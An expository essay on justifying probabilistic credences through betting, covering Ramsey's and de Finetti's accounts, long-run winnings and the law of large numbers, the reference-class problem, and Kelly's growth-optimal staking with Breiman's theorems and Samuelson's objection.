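# Justifying Probabilistic Credences by Betting and Long-Run Winnings

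## What is a credence, and how is it tied to betting?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Probabilism is the view that rational credences must obey the axioms of probability. Some philosophers and statisticians defend it by arguing that a person who wants to win as much as possible over many bets must bet as if she held one particular probability distribution (an assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes), and that this gives her a reason to have probabilistic credences. The argument belongs to a tradition that began in the 1920s with the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

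A ticket is a bet that pays £1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose Anna is deciding what to pay for a ticket on rain at noon tomorrow. Her credence in rain is 0.7, and her credence in a dry noon is 0.3. The ticket's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by her credence in it, which is 0.7 × £1 + 0.3 × £0 = £0.70. If she cares only about money, and about each pound equally, then buying at 60p looks good to her because her expected gain is 0.7 × 40p − 0.3 × 60p = 10p. Selling at 80p has the same expected gain. At 70p she is equally willing to buy or sell, so 70p is her fair price, and it matches her credence. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reverses this reasoning to measure Anna's credence by the price at which she is indifferent between buying and selling. He compares the procedure to weighing a lump of iron against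 copies of a standard kilogram, with the £1 payout as the standard weight.

Bets can also have stakes other than £1. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bettor pays qS for a bet with stake S. She gains S − qS if the proposition is true and loses qS if it is false. The number q is her betting quotient, and for a £1 ticket it is the price in pounds.

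People also want things other than money. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When Anna calculates an expected utility, she uses her credences as the probabilities. In the rain example, her utilities are just amounts in pounds. This keeps the arithmetic easy, but the simplification will soon be inadequate.

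The axioms that probabilism imposes on credences are short. Writing c(X) for a person's credence in X, Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives them as follows:

- No credence is negative: c(X) ≥ 0 for every proposition X.
- A tautology, meaning a proposition that is true by logic alone, has credence 1: c(T) = 1.
- If X and Y cannot both be true, the credence in "X or Y" is the sum of the two credences: c(X ∨ Y) = c(X) + c(Y).

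Given Anna's credence of 0.7 in rain at noon, the axioms require her credence in no rain to be 0.3. "Rain" and "no rain" exclude each other, and "rain or no rain" is a tautology, so the two credences must sum to 1. Her credence in heavy rain also can't exceed her credence in rain. The axioms don't determine whether 0.7 was a sensible credence. Schwarz treats the limits of the scale as a convention, since percentages would work as well, but the addition rule looks like a real constraint. Someone could be 0.4 confident that the home side will win, 0.2 confident of a draw, and only 0.5 confident that one or the other will happen. Defending probabilism requires an argument that something is wrong with having these credences.

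### Ramsey: belief as readiness to act

Any such argument depends on what the numbers measure. Ramsey addressed this question in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931. Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory* goes through the options Ramsey considered, starting with a "psychogalvanometer", a device something like a superior lie detector that would register degrees of belief directly. Ramsey thought such a device was at least conceivable, but none exists.

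Ramsey rejected the tempting view that a strong belief is one that comes with a strong feeling of conviction, which we could measure by introspection. He objected that it is hard to put numbers on feelings, and that the view is plainly false because people feel next to nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, for example, is as sure as he is of anything that a slice of bread he cuts will nourish rather than poison him, yet he has no feeling about it. Schwarz adds that if credence were a feeling, the second probability axiom would require people to feel the utmost conviction whenever they contemplate a tautology, and it is hard to see why rationality should require that.

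Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". Gillies, for example, shows his confidence in the bread by eating it. Bets are useful because they let us put a number on this readiness to act. Ramsey also saw betting as part of ordinary life. Someone who walks to the station is in effect betting that the train will run, and she would stay at home if she had too little confidence that it would.

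He called the old method of offering someone a bet to find the worst odds she will take "fundamentally sound", but he also thought it inexact, for reasons that are still discussed.

One reason betting prices can differ from credences is that money has diminishing value. An extra pound means more to a poor person than to a millionaire, and in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. Suppose Ben has only £1, values money in Bernoulli's way, and has a credence of ½ in rain. A ticket that costs 40p and pays £1 if it rains offers him an expected gain of 10p, but he should refuse it, as an exercise of Schwarz's shows. Buying it would leave him with either £1.60 or £0.60, and the average of the two logarithms (about 0.47 and −0.51) is slightly below zero, which is the logarithm of the £1 he has now. By the same reasoning, Ben will buy only at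 about 38p or less and sell only at about 62p or more. Neither price equals his credence, and between them he would rather not bet.

The obvious solution is to keep the stakes small. If Ben had £1,000, his buying and selling prices for the same ticket would differ by no more than a fortieth of a penny. But Ramsey saw that small stakes create another problem, "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies thinks an experimenter could usually find a stake too small to hurt but large enough to hold the person's attention, and that seems right for ordinary purposes.

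Another of Ramsey's reasons was that some people enjoy the excitement of a bet and others dislike it, so the price they would pay reflects taste as well as opinion. He also worried that offering the bet may change the opinion, much as putting a charge into an electric field disturbs the field being measured. Schwarz gives an extreme example in which he is confident that he will buy no bets today, but would be foolish to pay even 10p for a bet on that proposition, because buying the bet would make the proposition false.

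Ramsey's remedy for the trouble with money was to work out a person's utilities and credences together, from her choices alone. Zappia (2026) sets out the procedure in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*. It begins with a proposition whose truth does not matter to Anna in itself, such as that a certain coin lands heads. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a dinner, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the dinner on tails, or the reverse. Then her credence in heads must be ½, because with any other credence she would prefer one of the gambles.

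The coin can now serve to compare utilities. Let α, β, γ and δ be outcomes, and suppose Anna is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". The expected utilities are then equal:

½u(α) + ½u(δ) = ½u(β) + ½u(γ), and so u(α) − u(β) = u(γ) − u(δ).

Enough comparisons of this sort yield a scale, on which her best outcome can have utility 1 and her worst 0. With the scale in hand, Ramsey could measure her credence p in any other proposition F. He would look for an outcome γ that Anna values exactly as much as a gamble that gives her α if F is true and β if not. In that case p·u(α) + (1 − p)·u(β) = u(γ), which rearranges to

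p = (u(γ) − u(β)) / (u(α) − u(β)).

If α and β are Anna's best and worst outcomes, p equals u(γ). Suppose a gamble gives her α if it rains and β if it doesn't. If she is willing to swap it for a certain outcome with utility 0.7, her credence in rain is 0.7.

This method is ingenious, and it removes the dependence on money. Comparing one gamble with another also partly cancels out a taste for gambling, although the last stage compares a gamble with a certainty, where that taste could affect the choice again. Gillies does not believe in the utilities. He cannot see how anyone would compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading, and he regards Ramsey's idea that a person could rank all possible courses of the world as fantasy compared with a £1 bet on tomorrow's weather.

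A deeper reservation is that the equations hold only if Anna maximises expected utility. Ramsey called this a law of psychology, and thought it a useful approximation to the truth. But in a short note of 1929, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he faulted his own essay for treating partial belief as "a psychological phenomenon to be defined and measured by a psychologist", and replaced this with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Bertrand Russell took the note for a retraction, though he complained that it was too condensed to follow. Zappia mentions a more recent reading on which Ramsey was developing his view rather than abandoning it. On either reading, the essay treats Anna's 0.7 as something about her that helps to cause her choices, while in the note it looks more like a part of the theory that makes sense of them.

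### De Finetti: belief as a price

De Finetti reached a similar theory independently. By his account he had written it out in full by April 1928, and he was the first to publish, in 1930. He tied belief to betting more tightly than Ramsey had. Titelbaum reports that de Finetti equated a person's degree of belief in an event with the rate at which she would bet on it. This was in the spirit of operationalism, the doctrine that the meaning of a scientific concept lies in the operations used to measure it.

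He knew the objection about risk. In a passage from 1931 that Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, translates into English, de Finetti grants that in a single bet the love or fear of risk may influence a person more than her confidence does. His answer was to put her in the position of a bookmaker, who posts a price p(A) for each event A and must then accept any bet at that price, in either direction. If a customer chooses an amount α, the bookmaker ends up with

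α · (p(A) − 1) if A happens, and α · p(A) if it does not.

A positive α means that the bookmaker has sold the bet, and a negative α means that she has bought it. She does not know which it will be when she names the price. Gillies illustrates the reason for this with a share dealer, who will quote a low price if he knows you want to sell and a high one if he knows you want to buy. He has a motive to say what he thinks the share is worth only if he cannot tell which you want. De Finetti showed that clever customers can inflict a sure loss on the bookmaker unless her prices obey the probability axioms.

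The device works better against haggling than against fear of risk. Ben, who has only one pound, would prefer not to trade the rain ticket at any price between 38p and 62p, but the rules make him post a price anyway. That price may fit with his other prices, and the sure-loss result may well give him a reason to make it fit, but fitting does not make it a measure of how confident he is.

De Finetti used the method anyway. He had his students give betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football than anyone else, nearly always did best.

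Few philosophers still define a credence as a betting rate. Titelbaum points out that the definition breaks down when a person's betting varies from day to day, since it is then unclear which credence to assign her. Schwarz calls the betting interpretation indefensible. Philosophers now tend to think of a credence as a state connected to other attitudes and to many kinds of behaviour. A rational person with a given credence will bet in certain ways, but her betting is only one aspect of having it. Without the definition, a rule for betting rates is no longer automatically a rule for credences, so deriving one from the other takes a further argument.

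### The argument and its possible conclusions

With these pieces in place, the pragmatic argument runs as follows.

1. Anna's aim is to win as much as possible over many bets.
2. There is a theorem that the bets which best serve this aim are the ones that a person whose credences were given by a certain probability distribution P would make.
3. A person who bets in that way has P as her credences, or at least would have them if her beliefs and her bets were in order.
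4. So rationality requires Anna to have P as her credences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out the better-known argument from sure loss in four steps. That argument relies on the claim that if Anna's credence is 0.7, a ticket at 70p is acceptable to her. Step 3 above needs the converse, that if Anna is ready to deal at 70p, her credence is 0.7. De Finetti's definition would supply both claims. On the looser modern view, the first is plausible for small stakes, but the second is a further claim, open to the objection that people can have other reasons for betting as they do.

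The two arguments also differ in how many distributions they allow. Avoiding a sure loss requires only that Anna's prices be consistent with one another, and a great many distributions would meet that requirement. Winning as much as possible is supposed to single out one of them. This would appeal to anyone who agrees with Ramsey that freedom from self-contradiction is "obviously not enough" and that beliefs should also fit the facts. However, it requires a stronger theorem in step 2, one that establishes where P comes from.

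Steps 1 and 2 by themselves support the conclusion that Anna should bet in a certain way, given her aim. People often slide from there to the as-if claim that she chooses as someone with credences P would. This claim describes her choices, and it can be true of someone who has no such credences. Suppose a clerk in a betting shop buys and sells rain tickets at 70p because her employer told her to. She can see black clouds coming and is almost certain it will rain, yet someone who watched only her dealings at the counter could describe them perfectly by a credence of 0.7.

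Step 4 is the separate claim that Anna ought to have the credences. This "ought" can be practical or epistemic. Schwarz imagines being offered a million pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese. In his terms, the belief would be practically useful but epistemically irrational, since the offer is no reason to think it true. If credences P are merely profitable, Anna has only the same kind of reason to have them. Most probabilists make the stronger claim that a person whose credences break the axioms is epistemically irrational, even if she never places a bet.

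## How does repeated betting pick out a probability?

Step 2 of the pragmatic argument needs a theorem that singles out one probability distribution, and the simplest such theorem comes from games of chance. Suppose an urn holds 70 red balls and 30 black ones. Someone mixes the balls, draws one, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this 1,000 times. Before each draw, Anna hears a price for a ticket on red. She can buy one ticket at that price, sell one, or do nothing. The price changes from draw to draw, and whoever sets it doesn't know which ball will be drawn.

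If the price is q pounds, buying gains her 1 − q on red and loses her q on black. Her average gain from buying is therefore

0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.7 − q,

and her average gain from selling is q − 0.7. She should buy when the price is below 70p and sell when it is above. At 70p, the break-even price, both average out at nothing.

Suppose the prices 45p, 55p, 65p, 75p and 85p come up 200 times each. If Anna buys below 70p and sells above it, she can expect to win £130 over the 1,000 draws. If she switches from buying to selling at 60p instead, she will sell tickets for 65p that pay 70p on average, and her expected winnings fall to £110. If she switches at 50p, they fall to £50.

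With only these five prices, switching at 66p or 74p would do just as well as switching at 70p. The game singles out one number only if the prices can fall anywhere. If every price between 0 and £1 is equally likely, someone who switches at t pounds wins on average

0.29 − (t − 0.7)²

pounds per draw, and this is highest when t is exactly 0.7.

Suppose Anna now posts the price herself, as de Finetti's bookmaker does, and an opponent who knows the urn chooses whether to buy or sell. She posts 60p, so he buys every time. She collects £600 and pays out £1 for each red ball. With n draws and probability p of red on each, the number of red balls has mean np and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) np(1 − p). Here n is 1,000 and p is 0.7, so the mean is 700 and the variance is 210. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 14.5, which is roughly how far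 the result will stray from the mean. So Anna loses about £100, give or take £14.50. To avoid a loss she would need 600 red balls or fewer, which has a chance of less than one in ten billion. She would lose just as much by posting 80p, because her opponent would sell. At 70p he has no profitable side to take, although luck will typically leave one of them £10 or £20 ahead.

### From expected winnings to actual winnings

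Except for the last few figures, these sums are averages weighted by probability, and they don't tell Anna what she will have in her pocket at the end. For that she needs the law of large numbers. Take a series of independent random quantities with the same distribution and mean μ, and let Aₙ be the average of the first n of them. The law has two versions:

- The weak law: for any ε > 0, however small, the probability that Aₙ differs from μ by more than ε tends to 0 as n grows.
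- The strong law: with probability 1, Aₙ converges to μ.

The urn shows why the weak law holds. If a red ball counts as 1 and a black ball as 0, each draw has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variances of independent draws add, so the proportion of red balls in n draws has variance 0.21/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this proportion differs from 0.7 by ε or more is at most 0.21/(nε²). For ε = 0.05, this bound is 8.4% after 1,000 draws and less than 0.1% after 100,000.

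The law as stated does not cover Anna's first game, because changing prices give her bets different means. But she knows each price before the ball comes out, so only the colour is random and the same calculation works. Schwarz (2018), in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, extends the point to any series of different decisions whose outcomes are independent, as long as no single decision's stakes dwarf the rest. He also addresses the complaint that the law describes only the limit, so a person could bet as badly as possible for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, bet well ever after, and have the same limiting average as someone who bet well throughout. But the binomial variance used above, np(1 − p), applies to finite runs too, and by that calculation 1,000 draws are enough to make posting 60p a bad idea.

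In a comment on Schwarz's post, a reader pointed out that the law concerns the average, while a bettor cares about the total. The total varies more as the number of draws grows. Even at 70p, the standard deviation of Anna's total is £14.50 after 1,000 draws and about £145 after 100,000. The reader mentions series of independent bets, each with a positive expected gain, in which the average loss shrinks to zero while the total loss almost surely grows without limit. Schwarz's conditions exclude such cases, and so do Anna's £1 tickets. If she posts 60p, her expected loss grows in proportion to n, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of n, so she is less likely to avoid a loss the more draws there are.

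People have made money from this kind of reasoning. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* describes Cash WinFall, a Massachusetts lottery that raised its smaller prizes when the jackpot grew large. On one day in 2005, the expected value of a $2 ticket was $5.53. Three groups of players worked this out. One of them, led by an MIT student, spent $1.4 million on about 700,000 tickets on one day in August 2010 and took in about $2.1 million.

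The law supports only one move within step 2, from "this way of betting has the highest expected winnings" to "over many bets, this way of betting will almost certainly win the most". The word "almost" is necessary because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* stresses, even probability 1 is not certainty, and an urn with 70 red balls could produce black ones for ever. The law also doesn't supply the figure of 0.7. Titelbaum states the law as a fact about credences, namely that someone who obeys the axioms will be certain that the average tends towards her own expectation. A person with credence 0.6 in red on every draw, who took the draws to be independent, would be just as certain that 60p was the break-even price. She would be wrong about what is in the urn, and the theorem gives her no way to correct that mistake.

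The example also depends on several assumptions:

- Anna knows the proportion of red balls. Without it she would have to bet on an estimate.
- The draws are independent. If someone drew a single ball and used it to settle all 1,000 tickets, posting 60p would still have an expected loss of £100, but Anna would actually lose £400 or win £600. Outside casinos, dependence is common. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one failed course of antibiotics makes it more likely that the next will fail, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread.
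- The stakes are fixed at £1. A bettor who reinvests her winnings faces a different calculation.
- Each pound is worth the same to her, however many she has already won. For Ben, with his single pound and logarithmic utility, it isn't.

And the game is repeated, which marriages and careers mostly are not.

### Ramsey's crossroads

Ramsey used repetition differently, as part of his account of what a degree of belief is. In "Truth and Probability" he assumes that goods can be added up, and says that a belief of degree m/n is the sort of belief that leads to the action that would be best if it were repeated n times and the proposition were true in m of them. For example, a person with credence 7/10 that a draw will be red chooses the action that would be best if repeated over ten draws, exactly seven of which were red.

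His illustration is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one of the two roads is right. She sets off along it and sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The more confident she is, the less far she will go out of her way to check. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(x) the cost of walking x yards to ask. If d is the greatest distance she would be willing to go, Ramsey says, her degree of belief that she is on the right road is

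p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

To derive this, he imagines her making the journey n times and being on the right road np times. If she never asks, the total value is npr + n(1 − p)w. If she always asks and always gets a correct answer, the total is nr − nf(x). Asking is therefore better when f(x) < (r − w)(1 − p). At the greatest distance worth walking, the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives the formula.

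Suppose the right destination is worth 10 units, the wrong one is worth nothing, and every 200 yards of walking to ask for directions subtracts one unit. If the traveller would walk at most 600 yards to ask, she is willing to give up 3 units, so her credence that she is on the right road is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Over ten journeys, seven of them on the right road, she would collect 70 units without asking. If she walked 600 yards to ask each time, she would also end up with 70, which is 100 for reaching the right destination ten times minus 30 for the walking.

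These journeys are imaginary, since the traveller comes to the crossroads only once. Ramsey stipulates that exactly np of them go right, so he doesn't need the law of large numbers, and his equation is the expected-utility calculation multiplied by n. In the urn example, we used a frequency to work out the best price, whereas Ramsey starts with how far the traveller would walk and works out the frequency for which walking that far would be best. This method also gives a number for a traveller with no sense of direction, and nothing so far shows that the number is a good one.

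### Useful habits

Ramsey turns to good credences at the end of the essay. He thinks the human mind works by general habits. We should judge these habits, in his view, by whether they are useful, and judge single opinions by the habits that produced them. His example is someone who always forms some degree of belief that a toadstool is unwholesome when they see that it is yellow. Ramsey says it will in general be best for that degree to equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* quotes his parenthetical remark that this "follows from the meaning of degree of belief".

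The parenthesis draws on the crossroads example. By the definition, a credence of 1/100 leads to the action that would be best if one toadstool in a hundred were unwholesome. So if one in a hundred actually is unwholesome, that credence leads to the best action. Suppose a person gains 1 unit from eating a good toadstool and loses 50 from eating a bad one. Eating a hundred of them would bring her 99 − 50 = 49 units. She eats them if her credence is 1/100, but if it is 1/20 she leaves them alone and misses out on the 49 units.

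In this example, any credence below 1/51 would lead her to eat, so she doesn't need a credence of exactly 1/100 to make this choice well. As with the ticket prices, every other credence would leave her worse off only if she faced a wide range of choices. This may be one reason Ramsey wrote "in general".

*Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang 2025) fills in the argument in terms of the long run. Suppose a person keeps choosing A over B because she is more confident that A will get her what she wants, but B succeeds more often. She maximises expected utility by her own credences, yet over many choices she is overwhelmingly likely to end up worse off than if she had chosen B. In a single case, a credence that matches the long-run frequency may still serve her badly. For example, someone rightly 0.6 confident of rain may decide that an umbrella costs too much, and get wet.

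Tang also argues that by usefulness Ramsey means only the usefulness a belief has because it is true. Belief in hell is useful in this sense if hell exists and the belief keeps the believer out of it. Any benefit to public order doesn't count, and neither would the million pounds offered in Schwarz's example for believing that the moon is made of cheese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ramsey's condition as agreement with known frequencies. Tang replies that Ramsey never requires the frequencies to be known, and the words "in fact unwholesome" seem to me to support Tang.

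 The difference matters to Anna, because she can't act on a proportion that nobody has told her.

### Which series?

Matching a frequency is not enough for good betting. Tang describes a weather forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70% of days and announces a probability of 0.7 every day. Her calibration is perfect, since it rains on 70% of the days for which she says 0.7. Suppose that half the days start cloudy, and that it rains on 95% of those days and 45% of the others. Each morning she offers to buy or sell, for 70p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. An opponent who checks the sky will buy on cloudy days and sell on clear ones, gaining an average of 25p a day, so she loses about £250 over 1,000 days.

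This is an instance of the reference-class problem. One event belongs to many series, and the frequency differs from series to series. Today is a day in Bali, a cloudy day in Bali, and perhaps a cloudy day in the monsoon with a falling barometer. Each series has its own break-even price, so someone has to choose which series counts as repeating the bet before the price can be determined. This choice was easy to miss in the urn example because the rules specify what counts as another draw.

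Ramsey observes in "Truth and Probability" that we can connect a belief with an actual frequency only by treating the proposition as an instance of some general kind. He adds that the choice of kind is partly arbitrary and that the frequency can vary a good deal with the choice. In his toadstool example, the person's habit determines the kind, since Ramsey assumes that she thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools. But we can also ask whether her habit should take account of size, or of the wood where the toadstool grows, and then we again have to choose which series to use. In a later note, which Tang quotes, Ramsey wrote that to ask whether a belief is reasonable is to ask what usually happens in such a case, and that the question is "as vague as 'usually'".

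A natural answer is to use all the evidence one has. On Tang's account of justified credence, a person's credence should match the objective probability of the proposition given the grounds on which she bases that credence, and she should have no more inclusive grounds that would give a different probability. This rightly faults the forecaster if she can see the clouds. But the more evidence Anna includes, the fewer past cases resemble hers, and if she describes tomorrow's weather in enough detail, there will be none. She could leave out whatever is irrelevant to rain, but as Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear what counts as relevant evidence without appealing to probabilities, which the series was supposed to provide.

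Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. The long-run argument is therefore better suited to assessing Anna's policy for pricing thousands of tickets than to determining what one ticket on rain at noon tomorrow is worth.

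## What changes when winnings are reinvested?

In the urn game, Anna always bought and sold £1 tickets, so a bad run never reduced what she could bet next. Gamblers and investors usually stake part of what they have accumulated. Each gain or loss then multiplies their wealth by some factor instead of adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and "win as much as possible over many bets" can mean two different things.

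*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives a simple example. Someone starts with £1 and bets everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake, and tails returns nothing. Each toss multiplies her expected wealth by ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, and no other way of betting gives her a higher expected wealth. But she still has money after n tosses only if all of them landed heads, and the probability of that halves with every toss. After 20 tosses her expected wealth is about £3,325, but this comes entirely from a one-in-a-million chance of having £3.5 billion, and otherwise she has nothing.

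In this game, the bets with the highest expected winnings almost certainly end in ruin, whereas with fixed stakes they almost certainly won the most. Schwarz's long-run argument does not cover this case, because he assumes that earlier choices don't affect which decisions come later, and here a single tail ends the betting.

### Kelly's rule

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how to bet for the second aim. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is perfect, he should stake everything and double his money each time. If it is noisy, so that each tip is right only with probability p, staking everything still maximises his expected capital, but if he keeps doing so indefinitely, he goes broke with probability 1.

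Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction f of his wealth instead. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses his starting wealth V₀ has become

V = V₀(1 + f)ᵂ(1 − f)ᴸ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. As the number of bets grows, the proportion of wins tends to p, and the average change per bet in the logarithm of his wealth tends to

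g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is his growth rate. Its slope, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero at f = 2p − 1 and falls as f rises, so the growth rate is highest there. If p is 0.6, he should stake 20% of his wealth, and his growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201, or about 2% per bet.

For a gambler who starts with £1 and makes 100 bets with p = 0.6, different fractions give these results:

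| Fraction staked | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | £4.50 | £7.24 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | £7.49 | £50.50 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | £0.78 | £2,200 |
| 100% | −∞ | £0 | £83 million |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but the growth rate peaks at a stake of 20% and becomes negative at about 39%. Above that, the gambler's wealth tends to zero even though every bet is in his favour.

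For odds other than even money, *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin* (Whelan, 2023) gives the rule in its popular form, "edge over odds", which divides the expected profit on a £1 bet by the profit if it wins. A £1 bet on Schwarz's coin has an expected profit of 50p and a winning profit of £2, so the best fraction of wealth to stake is a quarter. Staking half would produce no long-run growth, because heads would double the bettor's wealth and tails would halve it.

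Kelly said that all this depends on reinvestment. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return.

### Staking everything on all the outcomes

So far the gambler has kept some money back. Suppose now that a bettor must stake her whole wealth on every round, but can divide it among several outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Outcome i has probability pᵢ, and each pound on it returns oᵢ pounds if it happens. If she puts a share bᵢ of her wealth on each outcome, then outcome i multiplies her wealth by bᵢoᵢ, and her growth rate is

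g = Σ pᵢ ln(bᵢoᵢ) = Σ pᵢ ln bᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln oᵢ.

Her shares appear only in the first sum. The odds affect how fast her wealth grows, but they have no bearing on which division is best. To find the best one, compare any division b with the division that matches the probabilities, bᵢ = pᵢ. The odds cancel, and b falls short by

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of b from p, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and so −D = Σ pᵢ ln(bᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (bᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, with equality only if every bᵢ equals pᵢ. Growth is therefore highest when her shares equal the probabilities, and any other division lowers her growth per round by exactly D.

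If the true probabilities are 60/40 and she splits her money 50/50, the shortfall is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201. This is the same number as before. At even money, a 50/50 split returns her stake, while a 60/40 split multiplies her wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, as Kelly's 20% bet does. After 100 typical rounds, a person who split 60/40 has about seven and a half times as much as one who split 50/50.

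It seems strange that she should ignore the odds. Suppose the favourite, with its probability of 0.6, returns only £1.50 per pound, and the outsider returns £3. A pound on the favourite returns 90p on average, yet under the rule she still puts 60% of her wealth on it. Kelly explains that bets can cancel. Out of each pound she bets, 60p on the favourite and 30p on the outsider return 90p whoever wins, so that 90p is as safe as cash. The remaining 10p is a bet on the outsider, the one worth backing at these odds.

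Dividing one's money among the outcomes is the most literal form of betting as if one held a particular distribution. In the urn game, Anna's credence showed up only as the price at which she switched from buying to selling. Here the bettor's distribution is the share of her money she puts on each outcome. Her shares can't be negative, they sum to 1, and her share on "A or B" is the sum of her shares on A and B. They satisfy the probability axioms however foolishly she divides the money, so the rules of the game guarantee coherence. Maximising growth adds a reason to prefer the true distribution to all others.

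When Kelly's gambler receives a tip, he should divide his money in proportion to the probabilities given that tip. The Bali forecaster who ignores the clouds would split her wealth 70/30 between rain and no rain every day. A rival who checks the sky would split his 95/5 on cloudy days and 45/55 on clear ones. By the formula for D, his growth rate would be higher by about 0.17, so his wealth would typically grow 18% a day relative to hers.

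However, the shares need not match the probabilities if the bettor may hold cash. At odds with no profit margin, many different sets of bets then give the same result, as Whelan points out. In practice, bookmakers take a margin. If each side of the 60/40 bet returns £1.90 per pound instead of £2, then by Kelly's formulas she should bet about 16% of her money on the favourite, nothing on the other side, and keep the rest. Those fractions depend on the odds, so nobody could infer her probabilities from the fractions alone.

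### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who bet fixed fractions of their money. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman removed this restriction in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowing the other gamblers to change their bets after every result. The paper considers independent repetitions of one game with known probabilities, fixed odds, finitely many outcomes and infinitely divisible money.

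Breiman's main result has a short proof in the game where everyone stakes everything. When outcome i happens, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is multiplied by bᵢ/pᵢ. The expected value of this factor is Σ pᵢ(bᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ bᵢ = 1, so the rival can't gain on her on average, however he bets. Breiman proved for the general game that the ratio almost surely converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival never risks his entire fortune on one result, and his shortfalls in growth rate add up to infinity, the ratio tends to zero.

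Even with these theorems, a rival can probably get ahead of her. He could aim for a 1% lead, raise his stakes after each setback until he succeeds, and then copy her bets forever. Since the ratio of his wealth to hers behaves like a fair game, he can succeed with about 99% probability. The other 1% of the time, he loses practically everything.

Breiman also proved that in a favourable game, where some strategy almost surely makes wealth grow without limit, no strategy reaches a very large wealth target in a shorter expected time than Kelly's. The theorem requires that the logarithms of the possible gains and losses are not all whole multiples of a single number, which is usually true of ordinary games with rational odds and probabilities.

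With a fixed number of coin tosses and a fixed target, Kelly's rule no longer gives the best chance of reaching the target, although its chance comes arbitrarily close to the best possible as the number of tosses grows. Breiman describes a strategy that does give the best chance, with stakes that depend on the bettor's wealth, the target and the number of tosses left. The stakes are the same for every coin that favours heads, so nobody could tell from them whether the bettor's credence in heads was 0.51 or 0.99.

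### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the theorems but not the advice to maximise growth. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he grants that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he sees no reason in this to change his tastes. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), he says the mistake is to believe that in a long series the bets with the highest growth rate also come close to maximising everyone's expected utility.

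Suppose Clara, whose utility is the square root of her wealth, is offered Kelly's even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, 100 times in a row. Whelan's formula for bettors of her type gives a best stake of about 38.5% of her wealth each time. At that stake her growth rate is 0.001, a twentieth of the rate under Kelly's rule, and she will very probably end up poorer than if she had followed it. But if she starts with £1, her expected utility is 7.1 with the larger stakes and 4.4 with Kelly's, because the extra utility she gets in the lucky runs outweighs the utility she gives up in the others.

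An appeal to the law of large numbers doesn't refute her. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum post, shows why with Schwarz's coin. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes half her wealth on each of 100 tosses ends with $100 if exactly 50 land heads. With 51 heads she ends with $400, and with 49 she ends with $25. The proportion of heads is almost the same in all three cases, but she will care a good deal which one occurs. Kelly's calculation uses only the case with exactly 50 heads.

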